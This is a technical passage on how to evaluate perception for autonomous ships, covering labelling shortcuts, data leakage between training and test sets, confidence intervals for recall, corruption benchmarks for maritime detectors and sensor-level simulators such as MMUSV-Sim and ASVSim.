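Labelling is slow, so most teams use shortcuts. Scherrenburg (2025), in *Maritime Dock Detection using Camera*, built the Dordrecht Dock Dataset from video taken on a workboat in the Netherlands. The boat's bow rose and fell with the waves, so the annotator drew boxes at the top and bottom of each movement, and a program filled in the boxes for the frames between. The annotator labelled only 4% of the 30,761 frames by hand, then reviewed the rest. For the Kiel images, software helped produce the labels and people checked all of them. A reviewer may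 notice a badly placed box more easily than a missing one, so it is safer to label at least part of a test set from scratch.

The rules for choosing images also affect what a test set can measure. *WUTDet* excluded images without ships and images with severe blur, so testing on it reveals little about false alarms on empty water or how a detector handles badly blurred images.

All 20 detectors tested in *WUTDet* scored higher in fog than in normal conditions, although the paper's text describes fog as making them worse. The best detector reached an AP of 72.9 in fog and 71.9 in normal conditions. This is probably because annotators can only label ships they can see, and a detector loses no points for missing an unlabelled ship. The foggy images contain 2.9 labelled ships on average, against 4.0 in the normal ones, so fog probably hid many distant and difficult ships, which then went unlabelled.

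### Establishing what was really there

The ferry could still hit a ship that fog hides from its camera. To count that ship as a miss, the developer has to establish its position independently, for example with a GPS receiver on board the hidden ship. The developer can then report recall both for the objects visible in the image and for all objects present. The first figure measures the detector alone, while the second measures the camera and detector together and is the one that matters for safety.

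Even an official chart can be wrong as ground truth. Pieper, Bogner and colleagues, in *Analysis of 3D LiDAR and 1D FMCW Radar Effectiveness for Distance Estimation*, compared lidar with short-range radar in the German port of Emden. They steered a boat towards a quay wall, turned, and ran parallel to it, using the electronic navigational chart as the reference. Against the chart, the radar appeared more accurate, and the lidar's distances appeared consistently too short. On inspection, the researchers found a structure with wooden planking that stuck out about 1.7 m from the quay and was not on the chart. The lidar had measured the distance to the wood, while the radar had often measured the distance to the steel wall behind it. Measured against the planking, which a boat would hit first, the lidar's average error was 0.42 m and the radar's was 1.1 m.

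Timing errors can also misplace labels. Suppose a developer uses a boat's GPS position to label it in a camera image taken from the ferry while the ferry is turning at 3 degrees per second. If the camera and GPS clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the label will be 0.3 degrees off. For the camera in the earlier example, with a focal length of 1,440 pixels, that shifts the label by 7.5 pixels. The same boat seen bow-on at 500 m is 6 pixels wide, so the label would miss it completely.

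Sjöblom, Benderius and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Reeds* that most earlier maritime datasets were not usable for developing navigation systems, partly because the timestamps were not accurate enough. They synchronized their own cameras, radar, lidar and motion sensors to within microseconds. The Kiel vessel did not yet have precise synchronization in 2025.

### Why each sensor needs its own set

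A developer who tests only the combined output of all sensors can overlook a weak one. If radar finds every vessel in the recordings, a module with a useless camera detector still passes, and the weakness goes unnoticed until the ferry meets a kayak that the radar misses.

The sensors also need different ground truth and different lists of conditions:

- **Visible-light camera.** The labels are boxes in the image, plus a measured distance for each object. Light, glare, haze and background matter most.
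- **Thermal camera.** Annotators have to label the thermal images themselves, because a person who stands out by body heat at night may be invisible in the colour image. The set needs variation in air and water temperature, and warm backgrounds such as sunlit quays.
- **Lidar.** The labels mark which points in three-dimensional space belong to which object. Rain, reflections from the water and the ship's own motion all matter. In a test tank, Gash and colleagues found that a lidar-based method for mapping and positioning worked well in calm water and poorly in heavy waves.
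- **Radar.** An echo has no recognizable outline, so the ground truth has to be a position from another source. The set needs different materials as well as sizes, and weak reflectors close to strong ones, such as the wood in front of the steel wall at Emden.

Labeling one sensor's data and transferring the labels to the others saves work, but any object the first sensor missed is then left out of the ground truth for all of them.

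### Keeping the test set separate

If a test image is nearly identical to one in the training data, a detector can do well on it by memorization. This overlap is called data leakage. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found it in most of the image collections it examined, and showed that models memorize near-identical images as well as exact copies.

Leakage between training and test sets happens very easily with video. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames from one voyage to training, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame fall outside the training set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. About 96% of test frames therefore have a neighbour in training that shows the same boat against the same shore, a moment earlier or later.

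*WUTDet* keeps one frame for every one to five seconds of video and splits the images 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. The paper describes matching object sizes and scenes across the three sets, but doesn't mention keeping all the frames from a voyage in the same set. The team removed images that looked very similar, but the scores may still be higher than the same detectors would achieve on a new voyage.

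The remedy is to divide the recordings by voyage, place or vessel before extracting any frames. Scherrenburg put all recordings of the same dock in one group. *UniqueShip* (2026), which uses recordings of ship noise, groups samples by the identity number in each ship's AIS signal. A harbour camera set could also be grouped by vessel, because the same ferries and moored boats appear day after day.

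When frames from the same sequence aren't labeled as such, software can look for near-duplicates. *SEALECT* (2026) combined several maritime collections without consistent sequence labels. It used a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, grouped images with nearly identical lists, and kept each group on one side of the split between training and test data. It then removed 630 training images that were still too similar to a test image.

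The leakage rate is the share of test images that have a near-duplicate in the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) calculated a rate of 75% when it split its images of data-centre hardware at random, and zero when it split them by group.

A developer can also check an existing split for leakage by deliberately copying test data into the training set and measuring how much the scores rise. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) did this in steps. Leaking 10 to 20% raised the scores sharply when the split was clean, but further leakage raised them by no more than 5% when the split already leaked. The evidence comes only from road images, so a small rise is better treated as a warning of leakage than as proof.

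Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Entrants in the thermal-image contest could submit up to three times a day for 11 weeks and use the scores to guide their next attempt. The winning team also had its models label the 381 test images and then trained on those labels. The contest report presents this as a good use of unlabelled data, and the gain seems to have been small. But an assessor who wants to know how a detector handles unfamiliar images would have to rule out this kind of training. The *Reeds* project ran every algorithm on its own central computers and scored it again when new recordings arrived, which makes it harder to tune an algorithm to one fixed set.

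### Easy ranges and familiar harbours

A test set can be free of leakage and still be too easy. The Dordrecht recordings begin as far as 1,200 m from a dock. For the main comparison, Scherrenburg used only images in which each dock was at least 5 pixels wide and high after the software shrank the image, which removed everything beyond 322 m. This limit is sensible for docking, but the better detector's mean average precision of 0.85 does not measure performance at longer distances, and performance was already falling beyond about 110 m.

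The choice of places matters at least as much. That score came from a dock of the same general type as most of the training docks. In a second experiment, Scherrenburg trained the detectors only on Waterbus ferry docks and tested them on three others. The better detector scored 0.40 on a dock that looked similar, 0.33 on a refuelling station, and 0.00 on a private dock. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set, but a developer who had tested only on Waterbus docks would not have known that the detector could score zero elsewhere.

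Scherrenburg also chose the confidence threshold that best balanced precision and recall in each experiment, which was 0.18 in the first and 0.29 in the second for the same type of detector. A ship has to use a threshold fixed beforehand, so its detector's precision and recall may be lower than the best values found in a test.

### When the camera changes

A new lens changes how large everything appears, as in the earlier example with the 30-degree view, so old results sorted by distance, such as those for "500 m", no longer apply. Results sorted by apparent size are more likely to carry over, though the new lens may blur or flare differently.

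A camera's mounting height changes the background behind a boat. On open water, any part of the boat higher than the camera appears above the horizon, and everything lower appears against the water. A camera 1.5 m above the surface therefore shows the top of a 2 m high boat against the sky or a distant shore. From a ship's bridge 20 m up, the whole boat appears against the water. A detector trained on one view may not work well on the other.

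A different camera model can change noise, colour and contrast even if the lens and position stay the same. The resolution at which the software processes the image also affects detection. In the *WUTDet* tests, one detector had an average precision (AP) for small ships of 3.7 on images of 640 by 640 pixels and 34.5 on images of 1333 by 800.

Wortmann (2026) trained detectors on one maritime dataset and tested them on another. Performance held up for medium and large objects but dropped significantly for small ones. The datasets presumably differed in both camera and location, so the cause of the drop is unclear. To isolate the effect of a new camera, a developer can mount it beside the old one for a few voyages and compare how well the detector finds the same boats with each.

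### What the existing sets cover

Liu and colleagues list 19 public datasets for vessels on the water. Most contain only visible-light images, and just two include a thermal camera.

The number of frames in a set is a poor measure of how much it covers. The 31,000 frames in *SeaClips* come from 74 clips averaging 14 seconds, or about 17 minutes of video. *MarPOT* (2026) draws on six months of operations, but its 10,101 images come from 13 sequences. The Dordrecht frames add up to 32 minutes of recording, and 45% of them show the same dock. *Sea Situational Awareness SeaSAW Dataset* (Kaur, 2022) describes SeaSAw, one of the broadest sets, as 1.9 million images from nine sources, taken with various cameras on different vessels.

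| Set | Sensors | Size | Place and conditions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoferry | Radar, lidar, visible and infrared cameras | 9 scenarios | Trondheim; two partly cloudy days in May 2021 | Three target vessels; publishes detections, not raw sensor data |
| *Reeds* | Cameras, radar, lidar, motion sensors | Several recording trips | On board and from shore | Online service open only at times during the project |
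| Dordrecht Dock Dataset | Visible camera | 30,761 frames | Eight docks; one day, fog then sun | No night; docks only |
| LaRS | Visible camera | 4,006 labelled scenes | Lakes, rivers and seas | No other sensor to confirm what was there |
| *WUTDet* | Visible camera | 100,576 images | Zhoushan, China; one vessel over three months | Ships only; no empty or badly blurred images |
| Thermal contest set | Thermal camera | 1,258 images | German, British and Dutch waters, 2023–2025 | Small; two object classes |
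| MULTIAQUA | Stereo, thermal and near-infrared cameras, lidar, radar | 3,293 frames | Day and night | Four broad classes |
| Kiel Fjord set | Six visible cameras | 50,000 images | One fjord; varied weather and light | Few examples of rare vessels |

A developer can test tracking and fusion on the Autoferry set, but needs the original images to run a new detector on it. For most ships, none of these sets can replace recordings from the ship's own cameras on its own route. They are more useful for comparing detectors and finding weaknesses to investigate.

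### Scores by condition

The table shows how far results can differ within one test set. Each row gives two scores for a single detector or method. All the scores are percentages, but they measure different things from row to row, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test and measure | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| *WUTDet*, best detector, AP | Ships over 96 × 96 pixels: 88.4 | Ships under 32 × 32 pixels: 56.7 |
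| *WUTDet*, best detector, AP | Normal conditions: 71.9 | Rain: 65.5 |
| MULTIAQUA, contest winner, overlap with moving obstacles | Day: 78.8 | Night: 35.4 |
| MULTIAQUA, second place, overlap with moving obstacles | Day: 70.3 | Night: 7.4 |
| Kiel Fjord, mAP at IoU 0.5 | Seamarks: 85 | Dredgers: 37 |

The drop in scores at night is striking because the methods could also use thermal and lidar data. Part of it may have occurred because entrants had access to the labels for the daytime images but not for the night ones. Even so, the daytime test alone would not have separated the second-placed method from the organizers' own reference method, which had almost the same daytime score and reached 37.0 at night.

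Small objects are the most persistent weakness. In the thermal set, 63% of labelled objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. On LaRS, Kiefer and colleagues report that detection rates were lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous. The best method's overall score of 57.3 out of 100 obscures the gap between its 95.4 on water, sky and fixed obstacles and its 43.0 on boats, buoys, swimmers and other separate objects.

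Those methods did not have to meet a strict minimum speed. In a separate LaRS contest, entries had to process at least 30 images per second on a small onboard computer. The winner found 70% of the moving or floating obstacles, and 63% of its detections were correct.

### How much a recall of 95% proves

A detector finds 190 boats in 200 test images, each of which shows a different boat. Its measured recall is 95%. Another 200 boats in the same conditions would probably give a slightly different figure, so the developer should report a range. One common method is the Wilson interval:

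(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of boats, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 91% to 97%. If the developer repeated the test many times with new boats, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true recall.

Now suppose the 200 images show only ten boats, with 20 images of each. All ten misses might involve the same boat, which the detector fails to find half the time. Since images of the same boat are no more independent than successive video frames, a standard correction replaces *n* with an effective number:

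*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of images per boat, and *ρ* describes how alike the results for one boat are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 200 images are worth about 19 independent ones, and the interval widens to 76–99%. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth ten, and it becomes 66–99%. With so few boats, even these ranges are rough.

Dividing the results by condition also widens the confidence interval. If only 20 of 200 different boats appear at night and the detector finds 19 of them, its night-time recall is 95%, but the interval is 76–99%. Narrowing it requires recording many more boats at night. The overall recall also depends on how many boats were recorded in each condition, so it describes performance at sea only after the results are weighted by how often each condition occurs there.

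With enough different boats, a developer can make a specific claim, for example that this detector, with this camera and threshold, finds 91 to 97% of leisure boats at 100 to 250 m in clear daylight and calm water. The calculation assumes that future boats and conditions resemble those in the set, so it does not cover conditions that nobody recorded. The Dordrecht recordings were made between 9 am and 3 pm, and more frames from those hours would not show whether the detector can find a dock at night.

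## Testing with deliberately degraded images

A developer who has no recordings in fog can add fog to the clear images already in the test set, and can add blur, sensor noise, rain, glare or dirt on the lens in the same way. The developer runs the detector on the original images, then on copies with one of these corruptions at increasing strength, and measures how far the detector's score falls.

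Each degraded copy differs from the original image in only one respect, so that fault must have caused any drop in performance. The waves, boats and camera are real, whereas a fully rendered scene has to imitate them. The labels also carry over from the clear image, so a ship hidden by the added fog still counts as a miss if the model fails to detect it. In real foggy images, such as those in *WUTDet*, annotators cannot label ships hidden by the fog, so failures to detect those ships are not counted.

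### From a clear image to a robustness score

A corruption is usually a short formula applied to every pixel. For haze, Liu and colleagues give

*g* = *f* *t* + *A*(1 − *t*)

where *f* is the pixel's value in the clear image, *A* is the brightness of the fog, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. In uniform fog, *t* = e^(−*βd*), where *d* is the object's distance and *β* is higher in denser fog. If visibility is 1,000 m, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, *β* is about 0.003 per metre. A boat at 100 m then keeps 74% of its contrast, and a boat at 500 m keeps 22%.

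Many fog filters do not account for distance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the most widely copied one as part of ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to a large collection of photographs. The filter lays a random cloud pattern over the picture, so it does not fade a distant boat more than a near one.

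ImageNet-C tests classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. The corruption error for corruption *c* is

CE = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*ᵣ(*s*, *c*)

where *E* is the classifier's error rate at severity *s*, and *E*ᵣ is the error rate of an older network, AlexNet, on the same images. Dividing by AlexNet's errors allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others.

For detectors, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, instead calculated the share of the clear-image score that a detector retains. The main maritime benchmark uses the same idea:

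rmAP(*c*) = (1/*S*) Σₛ mAP(*s*, *c*) / mAP(clear) × 100%

Here *S* is the number of severity levels, normally five, and a higher result is better. Averaging over all corruptions gives one overall score.

Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.90 on clear images and 0.88, 0.85, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.02 as the fog thickens. Its average in fog is 0.54, so it retains 60% of its clear-image score. A detector with the same clear-image score and 0.54 at every fog level would also retain 60%, but the two would behave differently at sea. The developer needs the five separate scores to find the severity at which detection collapses, and that severity can help set the limits of the operational design domain.

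Averaging results over corruptions can also hide a severe failure under one of them. In *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people from search-and-rescue drones, three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in simulated rain and all of it in simulated low light.

### Twenty-five corruptions on the water

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, built the main maritime version. The team was based largely at KU Leuven in Belgium, with one member at Delft University of Technology. They took the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with their original settings and added ten:

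- **Single faults:** rain streaks, drops on the lens or bridge window, sun glare, and an object partly hidden by something else.
- **Combined faults:** rain with fog, frost with fog, drops with low contrast, noise with low contrast, glare with motion blur, and a random pair.

The methods vary in how closely they follow physics. To simulate drops on the lens, the software traces how light bends through 60 to 300 small caps of water. To simulate glare, it draws a bright disc with four thin spikes at the top edge of a ship's bounding box. At the highest severity, the disc is 180 pixels across in an image 1,080 pixels high.

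The researchers applied the corruptions to three public datasets: SeaShips, filmed from shore; the Singapore Maritime Dataset, filmed mostly from shore; and SSAVE, filmed from a barge and a drone on Belgian waterways. They tested 13 detectors from four families designed for real-time use (YOLOv8, SSD, NanoDet-Plus and RT-DETR). They trained each one five times, without adding any of the corruptions to the training images.

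The table shows the percentage of clear-image mAP that each of four detectors retained on degraded SeaShips images. The mAP uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the percentages are averages over the five severities.

| Corruption | YOLOv8n (smallest) | YOLOv8x (largest) | NanoDet-Plus-m | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on lens | 98.3 | 99.3 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Sun glare | 95.5 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
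| Fog | 95.0 | 98.2 | 72.5 | 99.4 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| Zoom blur | 62.3 | 66.3 | 77.8 | 51.9 |
| Low contrast | 57.0 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 93.8 |
| Frost | 54.1 | 69.1 | 53.9 | 63.7 |
| Frost with fog | 41.7 | 60.4 | 24.3 | 56.3 |
| Drops with low contrast | 40.5 | 52.4 | 25.9 | 67.9 |

Combined faults did the most damage, often more than their separate effects would suggest. RT-DETR-R50 retained 99.3% with drops on the lens and 93.8% with low contrast. With both, it retained 67.9%, compared with the roughly 93% expected from multiplying the two separate figures. A developer who tested only one fault at a time would have considered this detector safe in both conditions.

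Scores on clear images were a poor guide to these differences. Ten of the 13 detectors scored between 98.8 and 99.8 on clear SeaShips images, but across all 25 corruptions they retained between 72.4% and 85.4% of those scores. The smallest and largest YOLOv8 models tied at 99.3 on clear images but retained 79.1% and 85.4% respectively. The larger one processed about a third as many images per second. NanoDet-Plus-m beat all three SSD detectors on clear images but retained a smaller percentage than any of them. RT-DETR-R50 had the best clear-image score and YOLOv8x the best robustness score, although their robustness differed by less than the variation between training runs.

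A relative score can also make a detector look robust when its clear-image score was low. YOLOv8x retained 84.6% of its clear-image mAP on the Belgian images and 81.7% on the Singapore images, but its average mAP under corruption was lower in Belgium, at about 70 compared with 81, because its clear-image scores were 82.8 and 99.0 respectively. A ship needs a minimum level of detection in bad conditions, so the developer should also report the absolute score, and preferably recall at the threshold the ship will use.

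### Blocking part of the view

The 15 ImageNet-C corruptions do not include a blocked lens. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found that a network can be robust to all of them but not to obstruction, so a blocked lens needs its own test.

Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested object detection on images of partly obscured ships in *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*, presented at a 2023 conference. They used 200 images from two fixed views of a lock in the port of Bremerhaven, with 672 labelled ships. They covered part of every ship with a patch of blurred noise, in 176 configurations that varied the patch's position, its brightness and the share of the ship's bounding box it covered, up to 90%.

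The researchers counted a detection as correct if its centre lay inside the true box and its class was right. They used this rule instead of IoU because a detector often draws its box around only the visible part of a ship.

The average F1 score (precision and recall combined) fell almost in a straight line, from about 0.9 with no obstruction to 0.1 at the highest level. But the score for cargo ships stayed near 0.5 from 40% obstruction upwards, and the researchers could not explain why. False alarms and wrong labels peaked when the patch covered 50 to 60% of the ship, and beyond that the detector usually found nothing.

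Obstruction also changed what the confidence scores meant. With 60% of a ship covered, correct detections had confidence scores similar to those of misclassified ships in unobstructed images. A threshold chosen with a clean lens could therefore discard many correct detections once the lens is dirty. Costa de Oliveira and colleagues propose measuring the obstruction during operation and accounting for it when interpreting the scores.

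These results look much worse than the benchmark's figures for partly hidden objects, where all 13 detectors retained 80 to 89%. Much of the difference probably comes from the severity levels chosen. In the benchmark, the mask at the lowest level does not touch the ship, and at the highest it covers an area equal to half the ship's box. The DLR patches covered up to 90%. Neither percentage is much use to a developer who does not know how large the obstructions on the ship's own cameras are likely to be.

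The DLR test placed a patch over every ship, while a real smear stays in one part of the image and many ships never pass behind it. A smear is still a concern for collision avoidance, because a vessel on a collision course stays at a nearly constant bearing. If the ferry holds its heading, the vessel stays at roughly the same place in the image. Rolling and pitching will move it around, but a large smear could cover it for much of the approach.

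Neither study measured this, because both scored single images. To test a whole encounter, a developer would have to add the same smear in the same place to every frame of a sequence. With a new random smear in each frame, the tracker could recover between misses in a way it could not at sea.

### Whether the filters resemble real weather

Simulated fog barely affected most of the detectors in the maritime benchmark, and YOLOv8x retained 98.2% of its score. But the fog filter ignores distance, and its severity levels do not correspond to visibility in metres, so this result does not establish that the detector works in real fog. The glare result also calls for caution because the simulated disc is fairly small and the method adds no reflection on the water. Real glare can saturate the sensor, as it did on the bottle-collecting boat.

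Wang and colleagues left testing their detectors on a separate set of real bad-weather images to future work. They point to earlier evidence that gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real ones. As part of that evidence, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reported that every training method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. But blur is easier to imitate than fog, because software can produce plausible camera shake without information about how far away everything is.

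Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) later studied road scenes in several kinds of weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, they tested many segmentation networks, which label every pixel, on both images altered with ImageNet-C filters and real photographs taken in bad conditions. They then checked whether the networks that did well on one set also did well on the other.

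| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the filters are a reliable stand-in for real conditions overall. The average score does seem useful for choosing between networks. Their conclusion is hard to accept for fog, because a correlation of 0.349 means that scores on the fog filter account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. The frost filter, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. Even a high correlation shows only that a filter puts networks in roughly the right order, not that a detector that retains 90% of its performance with the filter will retain 90% in real weather.

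Real faults also occur in more combinations than a benchmark can cover. The 19 single faults in the maritime benchmark form 171 pairs and 969 groups of three. Wang and colleagues always combined two faults at the same severity level, so they never tested heavy rain with light fog. Simulating a wet lens at dusk in rain would require at least three faults. Developers can choose the most likely combinations from the operational profile, but the resulting image also depends on how the software combines the faults. Liu and colleagues describe a model that applies low light first, then rain or snow, then haze, although real rain and haze are mixed along the line of sight.

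### When a detector has trained on the filters

Developers often add corrupted images to the training data, which can make a detector more robust but also makes the test easier to pass. Wang and colleagues offer their corrupted images for either training or verification but warn against using them for both.

In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added fog to road images using an estimated distance for every pixel. People found the result more realistic than an older method's in 93% of comparisons. Detectors trained on this fog did better than detectors trained on clear images when tested on foggy images made the same way. The advantage disappeared on real fog, where the detector trained on clear images had an mAP of 0.065 and the two trained on artificial fog had 0.063 and 0.059. All three scores are very low, partly perhaps because the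 real images came from a different dataset. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of the fog, but it does show that better scores on filtered images can come with no improvement in real conditions. With a suitable training setting, detectors trained first on artificial fog and then on real fog scored slightly higher than those trained on real fog alone.

Keeping the exact test filters out of training is not enough, because training on similar-looking distortions also raises the score, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. The researchers built ten new corruptions, chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C but to be about equally hard for an ordinary network. One training method, which adds patches of noise,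 cut the error rate by 8.8 percentage points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new set.

Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting the corruptions as one would split data, using some for training and holding back dissimilar ones for the final test. An assessor would then need a list of every distortion the developer used in training, including the standard ones that training software applies by default.

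Held-back filters still only simulate poor conditions, so the developer also needs some real recordings. A small number can be enough to reveal a large error in the filtered results. Suppose a detector finds 95% of boats in filtered fog but only 10 of 20 different boats in real fog of similar density. The Wilson interval for recall in real fog is 30–70%, well below 95%, so the filtered result is not a fair estimate.

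## Testing the module in simulated scenes

A simulator can put a kayak in front of the ferry, or show what the camera would record after the ferry turns away, because software generates the boats, the water and the movement of the ship under test. A filter can do neither, because it can only alter a recorded image.

Simulators differ in what they pass to the ship's software. In object-level simulation, the navigation software receives a list of positions, courses and speeds, as if a faultless perception module had already produced it. In sensor-level simulation, the software receives artificial camera images, lidar points or radar returns, and the detector has to find the objects in them, so only this kind of simulation tests the perception module.

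### What a pass in object-level simulation means

DNV, a classification society (a body that sets technical rules for ships and checks compliance), has published 55 traffic situations for object-level testing. In each, the ship under test meets one, two or three other vessels head-on, crossing or overtaking. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues intend the set for rapid "pre-screening", in which software that fails any situation needs changes before another round of tests (*Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, 2023). DNV's *maritime-schema*, a file format for such tests, stores a planned route for the ship under test and predefined paths for the others. The collision avoidance system returns its solution.

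MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) ran navigation software from Robosys Automation through the 55 situations. MARIN also tested the software in dense traffic taken from AIS records, among fishing vessels and close to shore. MARIN scored the software's decisions for safety and compliance with COLREG.

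Neither the October report nor MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) gives scores or mentions simulated camera, lidar or radar data. *Autonomy testbed for USVs* describes the test environment as a proof of concept for assessing collision avoidance systems. The word "validates" in the headline is premature, since MarineLink says the testbed should be able to validate such systems once it is mature.

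A good result in this campaign is evidence that the software chooses sensible manoeuvres when it has the right information about traffic, but not that the ship's cameras would have found that traffic. The generator that accompanies DNV's situations places each meeting 10 to 20 minutes ahead. Two vessels approaching head-on at 10 knots each are 9.3 km apart 15 minutes before they meet. At that distance, a boat 2 m wide covers about a third of a pixel for the camera in the earlier example, but an object-level test can give the software the boat's exact position from the start.

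Developers can make the input less perfect by adding position errors, as Løvoll and colleagues did, or by withholding an object until it comes within a realistic detection range. They still need measurements of the real module to decide how large the errors should be.

### A sensor-level test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a ferry's module would detect a kayak that emerges from behind a moored ship. The developer first needs a scene and some vessels. *MMUSV-Sim*, by Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), describes a simulator built on a video game engine. It offers an island, a port and open sea, with more than 30 vessel models from about 3 to 300 m long. The developer places the vessels and draws a path for each. Other simulators come with less. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*, by Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2026), describes a simulator designed for ports and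 inland waterways. It includes a container ship and a fishing boat, so the developer would have to import a kayak.

MMUSV-Sim has settings for time of day, weather, light and waves. It makes each vessel roll, pitch and heave (move up and down) depending on the waves and the vessel's size, but it does not calculate the forces of the water on the hull. ASVSim calculates how thrust, wind and current move a ship, but only in the horizontal plane, so the ship never rolls or pitches. Pitch matters in a camera test because one degree of it moves the horizon by 25 pixels for the camera in the earlier example.

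The sensor model then turns the scene into data. For a camera, the software draws the view from the real camera's position, with the same resolution and viewing angle. Li and colleagues' dataset would not suit the ferry in the earlier example, because the dataset's images are only 1,024 pixels wide with a 90-degree view. A 5 m boat seen side-on at 200 m spans 13 pixels in these images, compared with 36 in images from the ferry's camera.

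MMUSV-Sim pauses the scene while it records, so every image, lidar scan and position belongs to the same moment. This keeps the labels accurate but removes the timing errors that affect real ships, so the developer has to add them back to test fusion properly. Li and colleagues added such errors in an experiment in which several boats shared lidar data. A delay of 0.6 seconds in the shared data cut the best method's AP from 81.4 to 72.8.

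The developer can now test the detector offline or online. *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving* (Amini and Nejati, 2024) describes offline testing as scoring a network by itself on a fixed set of images, and online testing as placing it in a simulator where it interacts with its surroundings. In an online test of the ferry, the detections go to the tracker and the collision avoidance system, the ferry moves, and the simulator draws the next image from its new position. If the detector misses the kayak for two seconds at 10 knots, the ferry travels another 10 m towards it. The developer can then measure how closely the ferry passes the kayak, as well as the number of frames in which the detector missed it.

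The simulator already holds the shape and position of every vessel, so it can calculate the correct boxes for scoring without human annotators. Some tools work out the boxes from colour instead. For *SimuShips*, Raza, Prokopova and colleagues (2022) exported a second version of each image with the objects marked in flat colours, and a program drew a box around each patch of colour. If a colour stands for a class and not an individual vessel, two overlapping boats can share one box, so the developer should still inspect a sample of the boxes.

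Automatic labels can include objects that no sensor detected. Li and colleagues trained their lidar detectors only on vessels that at least one laser beam had hit, but scored the detectors on every vessel within 200 m. A vessel hidden behind an island therefore counted as a miss.

Simulator scores are also easy to break down by condition. For a single boat with lidar, AP fell from 81.0 within 50 m to 51.2 at 150–200 m. It was 45.4 for vessels under 10 m long and 30.5 for those of 100 m or more. Li and colleagues explain that a lidar may reach only part of a very large hull, which makes the ship's centre and full size hard to estimate. Some of the large ships counted as missed may therefore have been detected but given inaccurate boxes.

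### What the main platforms model

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed the Autoferry Gemini simulator for its ferry prototypes milliAmpere 1 and 2. *PyGemini* (Vasstein, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that does not depend on a commercial game engine. Raza and colleagues used AILiveSim, a proprietary simulator, to produce images of a route near Turku in Finland. *LiDAR Co-Simulation for Maritime Assistance System V&V* (Bathmann and Hahn) describes DLR's simulator for lidar alone.

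| Platform | Simulated sensors | Vessel motion | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoferry Gemini | Visible and infrared cameras, lidar, radar | Physics model | Infrared and radar harder to make realistic; tied to the Unity game engine |
| PyGemini | Visible and thermal cameras, lidar | Set paths plus wave motion | No radar or full motion physics yet |
| ASVSim | Visible and depth cameras, lidar, radar derived from lidar points | Physics model, horizontal plane only | No roll, pitch or heave; simplified radar |
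| AILiveSim | Visible camera, lidar, radar | Proprietary model | Source code not open to inspection |
| MMUSV-Sim | Visible and depth cameras, lidar, radar | Set paths plus roll, pitch and heave | No hull forces; radar models only visibility and range |
| DLR lidar co-simulation | Lidar | AIS tracks or a real vessel's live position | No camera or radar |

To test a harbour ferry that relies on cameras to find kayaks, good models of water, light and small boats are more useful than an extra simulated radar, because simulating more sensors does not make a simulator more accurate.

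### Why lidar is easier to imitate than thermal cameras or radar

To simulate lidar, the software traces a straight line along each laser beam and records the distance to the first surface it meets. This method, ray casting, needs little more than the objects' shapes and positions. *Simulation of maritime radar in a harbour environment*, an outline for a student project supervised by Brekke, Eide and Vasstein, describes lidar as perhaps the easiest sensor to simulate because each beam is either reflected or not. PyGemini also estimates the strength of each reflection and drops some beams based on it.

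A thermal image depends on the temperature of every surface. Even with a perfect 3D model of a boat, the developer would need to know how long the sun has been on the hull, whether the engine is warm and how wet the deck is. Good physical models of these temperatures may not exist.

Radar waves are much longer than light waves, so they blur and interfere with each other in complicated ways. A radar beam also widens with distance. ASVSim imitates this by taking simulated lidar points and stretching each one into an ellipse. Across the beam, half the width of the ellipse is

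*a* = *r* tan(*α*/2)

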